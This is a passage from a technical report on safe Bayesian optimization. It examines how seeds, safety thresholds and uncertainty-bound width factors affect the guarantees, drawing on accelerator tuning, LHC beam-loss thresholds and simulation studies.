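Three of the four simulated seeds in Zagorowska and colleagues' paper cleared the safety limit by 4.8, 5.4 and 5.8, but the fourth cleared it by only 0.005. The paper also lists an unsafe setting that matches the first seed except that its position gain is 30 instead of 10. Over those 20 units, the safety value moves from 4.8 inside the limit to 4.6 outside it, so a valid slope limit must be at least 0.47 per unit of gain. At that slope, the seed with the largest margin would reach at most 12 units along the 110-unit gain axis, and the fourth seed would reach about 0.01 units.

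That fourth seed also counts as safe only because the limit allows some sign of instability. The safety quantity is based on whether the peaks in the drive's response grow or shrink, and a positive slope indicates instability. The limit allows a slope of up to 0.005, and the paper's formula gives a slope of about 0.00495 at this seed.

A high slope limit has the same effect as a small margin. Kim and colleagues set the limit, L, to the steepest gradient anywhere in the search space. One of their two test functions is far steeper near the edges than in its safe regions. On that function, SafeOpt stayed stuck at poor settings even with ten seeds. On the other function, a simple dome, the algorithms found good settings sooner with ten seeds than with two, and most of the Gaussian process methods also made fewer unsafe trials, because the model had more information from the start.

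Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space*, faced the margin problem with settings made of on-off switches. The smallest possible change is one switch, a distance of 1, so a seed with a margin below the slope limit L certifies nothing new. Their ten seeds only needed a safety value of zero or more, so their margins could be zero. Their method caps the estimated slope limit at the highest safety value recorded so far, so that at least one setting can always certify its neighbours. This is a form of loosening, because the cap lowers the estimate when the search is stuck, without evidence that the function is less steep. The method made no unsafe trials in the first of their two experiments, but it could certify unsafe settings on a function as steep as the uncapped estimate.

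If the search barely expands from an operator's seeds, seeds deeper inside a safe region would work better. If it has stalled at the edge of a gap, the useful seeds are far from everything tested so far, where there is the least evidence. We can reasonably infer that this tempts operators to choose riskier seeds, but none of these studies measures whether they do.

### The arithmetic of screening

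Testing candidate seeds before using them can still let unsafe ones through, especially if an operator tries many and keeps whichever pass. Suppose a candidate's true value is 0.2 below the safety threshold and the measurement noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The candidate passes a single reading if the noise adds at least one standard deviation, which happens 16 percent of the time. If the operator screens ten such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or 82 percent.

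Averaging nine readings cuts the standard deviation to 0.067. The candidate now passes only if the average errs in its favor by at least three standard deviations, which happens about 0.1 percent of the time. But every reading at an unsafe candidate is a violation, whether or not the candidate passes, so testing ten unsafe candidates would cause 90 violations. Other rules cause fewer violations but reject more of the good candidates.

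| Screening rule | Candidate 0.2 below the threshold passes | Candidate 0.2 above the threshold passes | Average violations per unsafe candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above the threshold | 16% | 84% | 1 |
| Average of nine readings above the threshold | 0.1% | 99.9% | 9 |
| Nine readings in a row above the threshold, stopping at the first failure | under 0.001% | 21% | 1.2 |
| One reading at least 0.39 above the threshold | 0.15% | 17% | 1 |

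The last rule applies a margin of 1.96 noise standard deviations to a reading, whereas Kim and colleagues applied it to the true value. It rejects the bad candidate nearly as well as nine readings do, and the seeds that pass tend to have the margin that expansion needs. Every rule still leads to at least one violation for each unsafe candidate, because screening on the real system, like an optimizer with no safety rule, has to try a candidate to find out whether it is unsafe. Such screening makes sense on a test bench, or at reduced power if safety there carries over to normal operation, but not on a patient.

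### When a new seed is legitimate

An operator can legitimately add a seed when there is evidence of its safety that doesn't depend on wanting the search to continue. A stalled search is not evidence that an untried setting is safe. The evidence should concern this system in its present condition, and the safety margin should exceed the likely error in the evidence. For example, a plant's logs may show that it ran safely for a year at a setting nobody had thought to include. The algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues can also stop and ask an expert for a safe setting when outside conditions, such as the battery level, change and no setting is certified for the new conditions. The expert's answer is only as reliable as the reasons for it.

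The number of seeds also matters because SafeOpt's failure probability δ doesn't include the chance that a seed is false. If each of ten seeds has an independent 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 9.6 percent, nearly twice a δ of 5 percent. Adding the two risks gives an upper limit of 14.6 percent for the whole run.

There is no known documented case of a real experiment in which a declared seed turned out to be unsafe, but this is weak reassurance because papers often omit how the operators checked their seeds. The closest case is a simulation in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024), where the safety function changes over time. The single seed is safe at the start but unsafe at time steps 30 and 170. SafeOpt still classified it as safe, and its safe sets came to include unsafe settings. The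 paper's own algorithm, TVSafeOpt, accounts for change over time and detected that the seed might no longer be safe. In a second test, on a simulated gas compressor, TVSafeOpt's safe sets again contained far fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they also covered less of the truly safe region.

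## What the safety threshold means and what lowering it does

An operator who has no safe seed beyond an unsafe gap can lower the safety threshold h until the gap counts as safe. Whether this is dangerous depends on how h relates to the point where harm begins. The theory does not cover that relation. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), for example, takes h as known.

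### Three kinds of threshold

The word "threshold" can refer to three different numbers. The physical limit is the point at which harm occurs. The set limit is the value an authority or team chooses, usually with some margin before the physical limit. The entered threshold is the number typed into the algorithm, and it is the only one of the three that appears in the theorem.

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, dealt with all three when they tuned a proton accelerator in Switzerland. Particles that stray from the beam can damage the machine, so a protection system stops the beam when any of its monitored signals reaches an interlock limit. Where a signal also had a lower warning limit, the researchers gave the algorithm that one, and in their later configuration they subtracted another 10 percent.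 With an invented interlock limit of 100 and a warning limit of 80, the entered threshold would be 72. A trial that reached 75 would then be a violation for the algorithm without even setting off a warning. (These are upper limits, so loosening them means raising them.)

Some thresholds entered into the algorithm are not based on a physical limit. In the MovieLens test, Sui and colleagues wanted to avoid films that a user strongly dislikes, but they set the threshold h to the average rating, so even a film rated slightly below average counted as unsafe. Berkenkamp and colleagues based the threshold for their first quadrotor experiment on 95 percent of the starting controller's cost. A worse starting controller would have given a more permissive threshold without changing what the quadrotor could physically withstand.

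In medicine, the safety limit is often set relative to the existing treatment. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) requires that a new treatment do at most ω worse than the standard one would have done. Nobody observes what the standard treatment would have done, so the method estimates an upper bound for that outcome. The user chooses ω, and raising it has the same effect as lowering h. Such tolerances can add up. If five treatments in a row each become the new standard despite being 2 points worse than the last, patients end up 10 points worse off even though every trial respected its limit.

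### The same theorem with a weaker promise

The 2015 theorem holds for any h the operator enters. The formula for the width factor does not contain h, so changing h does not change the failure probability δ. But if the operator lowers h from 0 to −0.8, the theorem guarantees only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial has a true value below −0.8.

The example function from the earlier sections has its lowest value, −0.5, at x = 5.5. With an accuracy of 0.2, the search can certify a path between the two safe regions once h is below −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7. At h = −0.8, expansion from the seed at x = 2 goes as follows.

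| Step | Rightmost setting so far | True value there | Spare margin (value − 0.2 + 0.8) | Rightmost setting after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 5.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 10 |

The search has to run trials inside the old gap between 5 and 6, because even perfect measurements at settings up to 5 would certify nothing beyond 5.8. At an accuracy of 0.2, it needs at least two settings there, such as 5.6 and 5.8. With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and a width factor of 2, bringing the lower bound within 0.2 of the true value takes about ten readings at each setting, or about 20 for the two. Data from neighbouring settings would reduce that number, but SafeOpt would probably try other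 settings in the gap too.

All of these trials violate the original threshold. Software that counts violations against the current h will still report "no violations", which is correct by the theorem's definition. The 20 or so trials show up only if someone also counts violations against the original threshold.

In this example, lowering the threshold lets the search find the best safe value, 3, but that result depends on the shape of the function, which the operator doesn't know beforehand. If the function kept falling to −2 after 5.5, lowering h to −0.8 would extend the search only to 5.6, and it would never cross the dip. The function g from the second section stays at −0.5 from 5.5 to 10. With g, the search would certify everything up to 10, run trials at settings that were all unsafe under the original threshold, and find nothing better than the value of 1 it already had.

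A lower threshold also turns some false seeds into true ones. The seed at 5.8 in the previous section has a true value of −0.2, so it fails the theorem's premise at h = 0 but meets it at h = −0.8, even though the setting itself has not changed.

If the algorithm certifies settings using only the model, lowering the threshold far enough removes the protection completely. In the second section's example, with one exact measurement of 1 and a width factor of 2, the certified region extended 0.47 length scales from the measurement at h = 0. If the prior mean stays at 0, the region extends 0.89 length scales at h = −0.8. At h = −2, the algorithm certifies every setting, because the lower bound is already −2 before any data are collected. Kirschner and colleagues avoid this by scaling the safety data so that an untested setting counts as unsafe.

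### Correction or loosening

Lowering a threshold is a correction if there is new evidence about harm that would stand even if nobody wanted a better result. Otherwise it is loosening. Medical researchers face a similar question when they want to change the main outcome measure of a trial under way. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, asks where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed the trial's own results, and who is making the decision.

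Evans is wary of any decision based on the trial's own data. A run's own data can be good evidence about a safety threshold if they record harm itself, such as wear on a part. Safety readings alone show how close each setting comes to the threshold, but they can't show whether the threshold is in the right place.

Raising the safety limit for saccharin was clearly a correction. In November 2024 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) raised the acceptable daily intake from 5 to 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The old limit was based on bladder tumours in rats, and according to EFSA's *Saccharin*, scientists now agree that these tumours are specific to male rats and not relevant to humans. That finding doesn't depend on what sweetener makers wanted, though they may well have welcomed the change.

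Evidence about harm can also justify a stricter limit. At the Belle II particle detector in Japan, several superconducting magnets quenched (heated up and stopped superconducting) because the system that aborts the beam reacted too late. *Performance of the diamond-based beam-loss monitor system of Belle II* (2021) reports that a study of the recorded signals showed that a lower abort threshold would have prevented most of these quenches, so the team lowered it.

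Lowering h because a run has stalled is loosening, since a stall gives no information about where harm begins. It may still turn out well, as in the second section's thin-margin example. The function there never falls below 0.1, so lowering h to −0.2 would let the search through without any trial breaking the original threshold of 0. But the operator would have made the same decision on the same data if there had been a real gap. Measuring more accurately would also let the search through, and it would keep the original safety guarantee.

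### Temporary changes and redefined quantities

If an operator lowers the threshold for a single run, resetting it afterwards does not always undo the effect. At h = −0.8, the example search certifies every setting from 1 to 10. If the operator resets h to 0 but uses those settings as seeds for the next run, every setting between 5 and 6 becomes a false seed.

No known published case describes an operator lowering h during a safe Bayesian optimization run. The closest well-documented parallel comes from the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at CERN, where a temporary change lasted for years. Dust particles that fall into the LHC's beam cause bursts of particle losses, which can quench a magnet. If the losses exceed a threshold, the machine dumps the beam.

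In 2015 the team set the thresholds to prevent these quenches. Lechner, Albert and colleagues (2016), in *BLM Thresholds and UFOs*, report that dust still caused three quenches in the arcs and adjoining sections. Only one of the 12 dumps that occurred there without a quench may have prevented a quench. Auchmann (2016), in *UFOs, ULO, BLMs*, estimates that each dump lost about 3 hours of physics and each quench about 12. Thresholds strict enough to prevent the three quenches would have caused about 20 more unnecessary dumps, which would have lost about 60 hours to save at most 36.

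The team raised the thresholds by half in October 2015. That December, Auchmann (2015) wrote in *Triplet-Monitor Sig/Thres Scaling with Luminosity in IPs 1 and 5* that such increases should be temporary, but also proposed doubling the raised thresholds and keeping them there unless dust caused more than about 20 quenches a year. The relaxed thresholds, three times the original 2015 level, stayed in use until 2018, according to *UFOs* (2021).

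By the criterion above, this was mostly loosening, though the team did it openly and had good reasons. Papotti, Albert and colleagues found in *Macroparticle-Induced Losses During 6.5 TeV LHC Operation* that the original estimate of the quench level was about right. The new evidence showed that the thresholds prevented few quenches, and the team chose to accept some quenches in return for more running time. There were again three quenches in 2016, but that doesn't prove the change was harmless, because dust events had also become rarer. When the team suspected that one magnet had an electrical fault and that a quench might damage it, they cut the thresholds in that sector to a tenth. That was a correction, because the likely harm from a quench had increased.

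Another way to loosen a limit is to keep the number but change what it measures. Adding 0.8 to every safety value in the example and keeping h at 0 certifies exactly the same settings as lowering h to −0.8. In the reactor example, the operator could replace the peak temperature with the average temperature and still report a margin of 10 degrees. In the LHC proposal, the applied threshold is a master threshold multiplied by a monitor factor. Auchmann proposed raising the master thresholds fivefold and cutting the factor from 0.499 to 0.2. This would double the applied threshold, although the lower factor looks much stricter on its own.

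A redefinition can also be a correction. *Phase I study of vemurafenib in children*, a trial of a cancer drug for brain tumours, at first counted every severe drug-related side effect outside the blood as a reason to limit the dose. The researchers later excluded severe rash, diarrhoea, infection, fever and sensitivity to light if treatment brought them under control within seven days, because other Genentech/Roche trials had shown that doctors can manage these effects well. This evidence is about harm and comes from outside the trial, so there is a good case that the change was a correction, even though the drug's maker has an interest in its success. Counts of dose-limiting effects under the old and new definitions are still not comparable.

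A fixed safety threshold can become less protective when operating conditions change. Raising the LHC's beam energy to 7 TeV would lower the quench limit of its main dipole magnets by about 20 percent, while the same number of lost protons would deposit 7 to 8 percent more energy per unit of volume, according to *LHC operation and the High-Luminosity LHC upgrade project* (2025). A threshold that allowed the same number of lost protons as before would therefore allow about a third more energy per unit of volume relative to the quench limit.

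### What safety margins are for

A margin is useful partly because the theorem covers only a setting's average safety value. On a machine that varies from run to run, a setting whose average lies exactly at the limit will fall below it about half the time. With normally distributed variation and a standard deviation of 0.2, a margin of 0.39 reduces that share to 2.5 percent. Over 100 independent trials at the edge of the safe set, the chance of at least one result below the limit would still be 92 percent, and reducing it to 5 percent takes a margin of 0.66. Kirschner and colleagues recommend a positive margin for this reason. In an early run without one, the protection system stopped the beam, and they name noise close to a limit as a possible cause.

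Margins also allow for errors in the model and for doubt about where the physical limit lies. However, *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that a stricter threshold usually requires more trials, although it leads to fewer violations. The paper also recommends physical interlocks or emergency shutdown conditions on safety-critical machines, so that protection doesn't depend on the entered threshold alone.

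If nobody records what a margin is for, several people may each add one for the same risk. Three successive margins of 10 percent lower an upper limit of 100 to about 73. Eckert, Isaksson and colleagues (2020), in *Design margins in industrial practice*, studied a truck manufacturer between 2013 and 2018 and found that employees often did not disclose how much margin they had added or why. They warn that companies can add margins twice, once to the requirements and once to the product, often for similar reasons.

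A team that expects its threshold to be cut has a reason to hide extra margin in it. Suppose the reactor team believes it needs a threshold of 10 degrees but asks for 20 because it expects a manager to halve the request. If the manager leaves the threshold at 20, the search can expand much less from its starting point. In the first section's example, the trials at the seed certified feed rates up to 13 litres per hour with a threshold of 10, but would have certified only up to 11 with a threshold of 20. The search is then more likely to stall. Cutting the threshold back to 10 does no harm, which may persuade the manager that the next threshold can safely be lowered too, even if a team has set it honestly.

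This account of padding is an inference. Eckert and colleagues cite earlier research that treats bias in design values as room for negotiation, and they document undisclosed margins in their own study, but they do not show that anyone inflated a margin because of an expected cut.

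## Narrower uncertainty bounds and the loss of the guarantee

An operator can also expand the search by narrowing the uncertainty bounds, without changing the seeds or the safety threshold. Narrower bounds raise the lower bound at every setting, so more settings clear the threshold on the same data. In the first section's reactor example, the model predicted a gap of 30 degrees at the seed, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The threshold was 10 degrees and the slope limit was 4 degrees for each litre per hour. With those figures fixed, the width factor alone determines which feed rates join the safe set.

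| Width factor | Lower bound at the seed | Margin above the threshold | Certified feed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 8 | 10 to 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 14 | 10 to 13 |
| 1 | 27 | 17 | 10 to 14 |
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 to 15 |

Using a width factor of 0 means treating the prediction as exact. Lowering the factor from 4 to 1 adds feed rates of 13 and 14 to the safe set, although no new data from the reactor suggests that they are safe.

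If an operator lowers the threshold, the 2015 theorem still holds for the new threshold. Using narrower bounds than the theorem requires removes the guarantee for every threshold, because the proof assumes that the bounds contain the true function. The operator can still set the failure probability δ to 0.01, but the theorem no longer limits the chance of a violation to 1%. Narrowed bounds are in one respect easier to detect afterwards than a lowered threshold, because the original threshold stays in the software and a reading well below it still shows up as a violation.

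### What the theorem requires and what people use

In the first section's example, with an information gain γ of 5, ten trials, a δ of 0.05 and a norm bound of 2, the 2015 formula gave a width factor of about 470. The width factor is the square root of a sum, and almost all of that sum comes from the formula's second term, 300γ·log³(t/δ). The logarithm of 10/0.05 is 5.3 and its cube is about 149, so the term is 300 × 5 × 149, or roughly 223,000, while the norm adds only 8. Even with δ set to 1, which gives up all assurance, the formula yields 135. In the reactor, with a width factor of 470, the lower bound at the seed would not rise above the threshold until the standard deviation had fallen from 3 degrees to about 0.04.

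In practice, people use much smaller width factors. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 in their quadrotor work, as did Turchetta and colleagues in a 2016 paper. Helwa and colleagues (2019) and Baumann and colleagues (2021) used 3, and Sukhija and colleagues used 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation that calculated a valid width factor. Sui and colleagues did not report the value they used for the experiments in the original SafeOpt paper, but Fiedler and colleagues infer that it also came from a rule of thumb. Kirschner and colleagues tuned their particle accelerators with a width factor of 1. For a single normally distributed quantity, the true value lies beyond a one-sided bound of that width 16 percent of the time.

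In December 2025, Tokmak and colleagues wrote that most algorithms of this kind still fix the width factor at a constant, which makes their guarantees meaningless in practice. According to Stenger and colleagues, the quadrotor paper introduced safe Bayesian optimization to control engineering and robotics, and its width factor of 2 may have spread along with the method. Narrow bounds are well documented as defaults that researchers chose before a run, but there are no documented cases of anyone narrowing them because a search had stalled.

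### A bound that a program can calculate

The 2018 formula, which gave a width factor of about 4 in the first section's example, removed the huge constant. It still contains the maximum information gain γ, which is hard to work out. Fiedler and colleagues replaced it with a bound that follows from a 2012 doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and that the program can calculate from the trials it has run:

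β = B + (s/√v)·√(ln det(I + K/v) + 2·ln(1/δ)).

Here, s describes the size of the noise, v is the noise variance the model assumes, K is the table of kernel values for every pair of trials, I is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant. Half the logarithm of the determinant is the information the actual trials provided.

In the second section's example, every trial at the seed returned a value of 1, the threshold was 0 and the noise variance was 0.1. After three trials, the determinant is 1 + 3/0.1 = 31. With a norm bound of 2 and a δ of 0.05, the width factor is 2 + √(3.4 + 6.0), or about 5.1, which puts the lower bound above the threshold. The old formula's width factor of 470 required about 22,000 trials to get there, so most of that width came from a crude proof.

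Better mathematics can shrink the second term of the new formula but not the first. Before any trial, the model predicts 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 1. A function with a norm of 10 can be as low as −10 at any one setting. Bounds that contain every such function must therefore reach from −10 to 10, so the width factor has to be at least 10. A constant of 2 is valid only if the true norm is below 2, and nobody running a real machine knows whether it is.

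### Simulations with a width factor of 2

Fiedler and colleagues first tested how often such bounds fail. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10 under the squared exponential kernel. For each function, they created 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process to each data set, using the correct kernel and length scale. They checked whether bounds with a width factor of 2 contained the whole function. On average, part of the function lay outside the bounds in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

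Individual functions differed widely from the average. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so at most about a quarter of them can have had failure rates between 25 and 75 percent. The rest must have broken the bounds either fairly rarely or most of the time. The result therefore depended more on the function than on the noise, and an operator with an unfavourable function cannot expect a second run to go better.

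A broken bound does not always lead to a violation, since it may fail at a setting that isn't used to certify others. This matters for the first test because some of the failures may have been far from any data. In the preprint, Fiedler and colleagues describe measuring only between 0 and 1 but checking the bounds from −2 to 2, although the published text defines the functions on the range from 0 to 1.

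In the second test, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run, starting from known safe settings. For each function, they set the safety threshold 0.2 standard deviations below the function's average value, which made part of the range safe and the rest unsafe. They set the slope limit 10 percent above the steepest true slope. One version of the algorithm used a width factor of 2. The other versions, which the researchers call Real-β-SafeOpt, calculated the width factor from the new bound with a δ of 0.01 and differed from one another only in the norm bound.

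| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width factor 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Calculated, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Calculated, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Calculated, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

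Final performance is the chosen setting's margin above the threshold divided by the best setting's margin. On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with a width factor of 2 violated the threshold at least once. No runs did with the valid bound and the true norm, but 1,338 did when the norm was understated at 2.5.

The row for a norm bound of 2.5 shows how an invalid bound can look acceptable. Its average violation rate was 0.86 percent, below the nominal limit of 1 percent. But the theorem's limit applies to each function that satisfies its assumptions, and the rate on the worst function was more than 13 percent. A team that tested these settings on typical functions and looked only at the average would have accepted them. The uncertainty bounds were too narrow even though the calculated width factor in this row was always above 2.5, which made them wider than those in the first row.

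Valid uncertainty bounds can prevent the search from starting. With the correct norm, 30 percent of the runs never started, and with a norm bound twice as high as necessary, 68 percent did not. An operator who guesses a high norm bound to be careful is likely to end up with a search that does nothing.

In these simulations, the algorithm had the correct kernel and length scale, a known noise level, and a slope limit calculated from the true function. The first two rows therefore show that a width factor below the valid one is enough to cause violations even when everything else is correct. Real machines add further errors because an operator cannot count on those other inputs being right.

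However, the violation rates do not carry over to real machines. Fiedler and colleagues chose the norm of 10, and with a norm of 1, a width factor of 2 might have caused few or no violations. Their thresholds also made much of each function unsafe, whereas an engineer may be tuning a machine whose dangerous settings are far away. The violation counts treat a reading just below the threshold the same as a crash.

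Hardware runs without violations do not show that the bounds are valid either. If 3.95 percent of runs include a violation, a team that does ten runs has a 67 percent chance of seeing none. Published successes with a width factor of 2 or 3 are thus to be expected whether the bounds are valid or moderately too narrow.

### Other settings with the same effect

The width factor is the most visible of several inputs that control how much the algorithm relies on its model. Under model-based certification, the length scale is another. In the second section's example, a single exact measurement, with a value of 1, certified settings up to 0.25 length scales away when the width factor was 4 and up to 0.47 when it was 2. An operator who keeps the width factor at 4 and multiplies the length scale by 1.9 gets the same larger safe set, but the published width factor still looks strict.

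Fiedler and colleagues also tested this error with functions from a rougher kernel, the Matérn 3/2. They gave the model a length scale four times the true one but kept the calculated width factor. Violations occurred in 12.57 percent of all runs. The paper also reports 943 violations in 10,000 runs for the worst function, which is below that average, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. The width factor failed because the norm depends on the kernel. For this kernel, quadrupling the length scale can make a function's norm up to eight times as large, so a norm bound of 10 that was correct for the true length scale may be far too low. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference to performance, and the researchers suspect that the length scale matters more.

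Many programs for Bayesian optimization re-estimate the length scale from the data during a run. With only a few measurements on a flat stretch of the function, the estimate can be much too long, and the safe set then grows without anyone deciding to relax the safety criteria. Fiedler and colleagues note that theoretical guarantees for such automatic fitting are only slowly emerging.

Under the slope rule, halving the slope limit L doubles the distance over which a given margin certifies other settings. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating L from trials is unsuitable when no violation is acceptable, because those trials would have to be safe before L was known.

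The norm bound is the hardest to set. A process engineer can interpret a slope limit of 4 degrees per litre, but a norm of 10 does not correspond to any quantity that people measure. Mathematicians can describe the norm in several ways, for instance as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which anyone has used engineering knowledge to derive a numerical upper limit on it.

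Trials can show that an operator's norm bound is too low but never that it is high enough. Suppose two exact measurements give 1 and −1 at settings whose correlation under the kernel is 0.9. A function with a small norm has similar values at such closely correlated settings, so a difference this large means the norm is at least √(2/0.1), or about 4.5. No set of measurements can prove that it is at most 4.5, because the function may vary sharply between the measured settings. A method that estimates an upper limit from data therefore has to make some further assumption about the function.

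### Tuning accelerators by eye

Kirschner and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland published a rare account of how people set these inputs on a large machine. They rescaled the allowed range of each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and used a length scale of 0.2. They consider this length scale appropriate if changing a parameter by less than 10 percent of its range has only a moderate effect and cannot suddenly push a safety signal to its critical value.

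For a new system, Kirschner and colleagues recommend plotting the predicted safe set after the first safe trial and showing it to an expert. If the expert thinks it is too large or too small, the operator adjusts the length scale or the allowed range of the parameter. They illustrate the risk of too long a length scale with an invented function and length scales of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. With 0.5, the model wrongly classified an unsafe region as safe after the first measurement, and the algorithm then ran a trial there. If the corrected model predicts no safe setting within the permitted step after such a mistake, they advise going back to an earlier safe setting and using a shorter length scale.

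Whether this procedure counts as loosening depends on what the expert knows. If an expert has spent years watching how beam losses respond to a magnet and lengthens a needlessly short length scale on that evidence, the change is a correction. It is loosening if the only reason is that the safe set looks disappointingly small, though the plot looks the same in both cases. Kirschner and colleagues recommend changes in both directions and also used the plots to calibrate the model during the search, but they kept the kernel settings fixed in their reported runs.

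Their first experiment on the proton accelerator tuned five magnets at low beam intensity, with 224 safety signals. None of the safe variants stopped the beam. The same algorithm without its safety rule triggered the protection system at trial 19, and Nelder-Mead, a common search method that does not model safety, triggered it at trial 12.

The second experiment tuned 16 magnets at full intensity. One safe variant completed its search twice without interruption. Another, which adjusts one magnet at a time, triggered the protection system after about 110 trials. Besides noise near a limit, which the previous section mentioned, Kirschner and colleagues suspect their model setup. To save computing time, they had combined all 224 signals into one by taking whichever was closest to its limit. The combined signal has a kink wherever one signal overtakes another. Under the smooth kernel they used,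 a function with a kink has no finite norm, so the formula could not have given a valid width factor.

Combining signals can work without trouble. At the institute's free-electron laser, the team merged 16 loss monitors into one constraint and observed no losses during the run. But the good results on either machine are hard to attribute to a width factor of 1, because other safeguards were in place. The low-intensity runs had the safety margins described in the previous section, and the protection system would have stopped the beam before serious damage. The team's preferred variants also moved at most a tenth of the parameter range per step.

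There is a reasonable defence of constant width factors, which Fiedler and colleagues partly accept. They acknowledge that such constants have worked in applications, and they conclude in their preprint that SafeOpt as people run it gives cautious behaviour rather than hard safety. In their simulations, 96 percent of runs with a width factor of 2 had no violation, and runs with this factor found better settings on average than runs with valid bounds. That is a good trade-off for a robot that lands on a padded floor when it fails. Cautious behaviour is not enough for a patient at risk of a seizure, or for anyone who quotes the theorem's 99 percent in a safety report.

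### Taking the model out of the safety rule

Since nobody can supply a reliable norm bound, Fiedler and colleagues also propose a method that does not need one. Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, still uses a Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but the model has no say in which settings are safe. If a trial at x gives the reading y, a new setting x′ joins the safe set when

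y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest error that a reading can have.

The proof is the same as SafeOpt's, with y − E in place of the model's lower bound. The reading y is at most E above the true value at x, so the true value is at least y − E. The slope limit then guarantees that x′ is safe. The argument applies to every later trial, provided the seeds are safe.

Suppose the reactor's thermometer is never wrong by more than 3 degrees. A reading of 30 at the seed is then enough to certify feed rates up to 14 litres per hour, because 30 − 3 − 4·4 = 11. Even if the true gap at the seed was only 27 degrees, the gap at 14 is still at least 11 degrees. No error within this limit can cause a violation, so the guarantee does not need a failure probability δ.

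In the simulations with correct inputs, LoSBO had no violations, and only 0.018 percent of its runs never started. Its final performance was 90.90 percent, better than every version of SafeOpt in the table. It used a width factor of 2 to choose its trials, and the operator can change that number or refit the length scale during a run without affecting safety. Of the inputs this report has discussed, only the seeds, the threshold, L and E can still make LoSBO unsafe, and an engineer can question each of them in physical terms.

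The guarantee depends heavily on two of those inputs, the slope limit L and the noise limit E. If L is too low, the proof fails. The simulated LoSBO runs used a value of L calculated from the true function, so they don't show what happens when an operator guesses it. The proof also assumes that noise never exceeds E, but normally distributed noise has no upper limit. With E set at three standard deviations, each reading has a 0.13 percent chance of being too high by more than E. Over 100 trials, the chance of at least one such reading is about 13 percent, although it will not always lead to a violation.

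LoSBO uses single readings to certify that settings are safe, so repeating a trial at one setting helps only if one of the readings happens to come out higher. SafeOpt's Gaussian process instead averages out the noise across repeated trials. The proof that SafeOpt eventually covers its reachable set also does not carry over to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions, though they found none in their tests.

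The choice of E also affects false alarms. Noise can push the reading for a barely safe setting below the threshold, which might trigger an emergency stop on a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues therefore set E to twice the noise limit in their experiments. Every newly certified setting then has a true value at least one noise limit above the threshold, so its readings never fall below it. In the reactor, this would reduce the feed rates certified by the first reading from 14 to 13.

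Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a finite list of candidate settings, which becomes impractically long with more than about three adjustable quantities. A second variant, LoS-GP-UCB, keeps the same safety rule but searches the safe set without a list. The researchers ran it on test functions with up to ten adjustable quantities.

### Bounds for other kinds of noise

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm bound but remove an assumption about measurement noise. The formulas above require large measurement errors to be very rare, and most also assume the noise is equally strong at every setting. Radar readings and network delays often violate the first condition, and a controller that shakes a machine harder at some settings violates the second.

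Their method needs a way to generate artificial noise that behaves like the real noise. Before each trial, the program draws many samples of this noise and uses the largest as the noise limit for that trial. A result from the theory of random sampling determines how many samples it needs. With their settings and a single function to learn, it needs 71 for the first trial and 128 for the twentieth. The width factor is the norm bound plus a term that grows with the noise limits of all the trials so far. Their guarantee holds with 90 percent probability and 99.9 percent confidence, where the confidence accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative set of samples.

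On an invented function with strong, uneven noise, the standard bounds led to violations and the new ones did not. But the comparison favours the new method, because the researchers gave the standard bounds a noise size of 0.00001. At a setting of 0.5, the actual noise had a standard deviation of about 0.11, roughly 10,000 times as large. The test shows that understating the noise size can be dangerous, but not how the standard bounds would have performed with a realistic one.

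They also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a violation. They had scaled the invented functions to have a norm of 1, so their norm bound of 1 was correct for those functions. They used the same bound for the arm, where the true norm is unknown.

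## Whether caution pushes operators to loosen the settings

A safety method that keeps people from good results may tempt them to weaken it. Applied to safe Bayesian optimization, the claim is that the method's own caution leads operators to declare doubtful seeds, lower the threshold or narrow the uncertainty bounds. No known study counts how often operators do this after a search has stalled, or asks them why. The claim is therefore an inference, and it rests on six premises:

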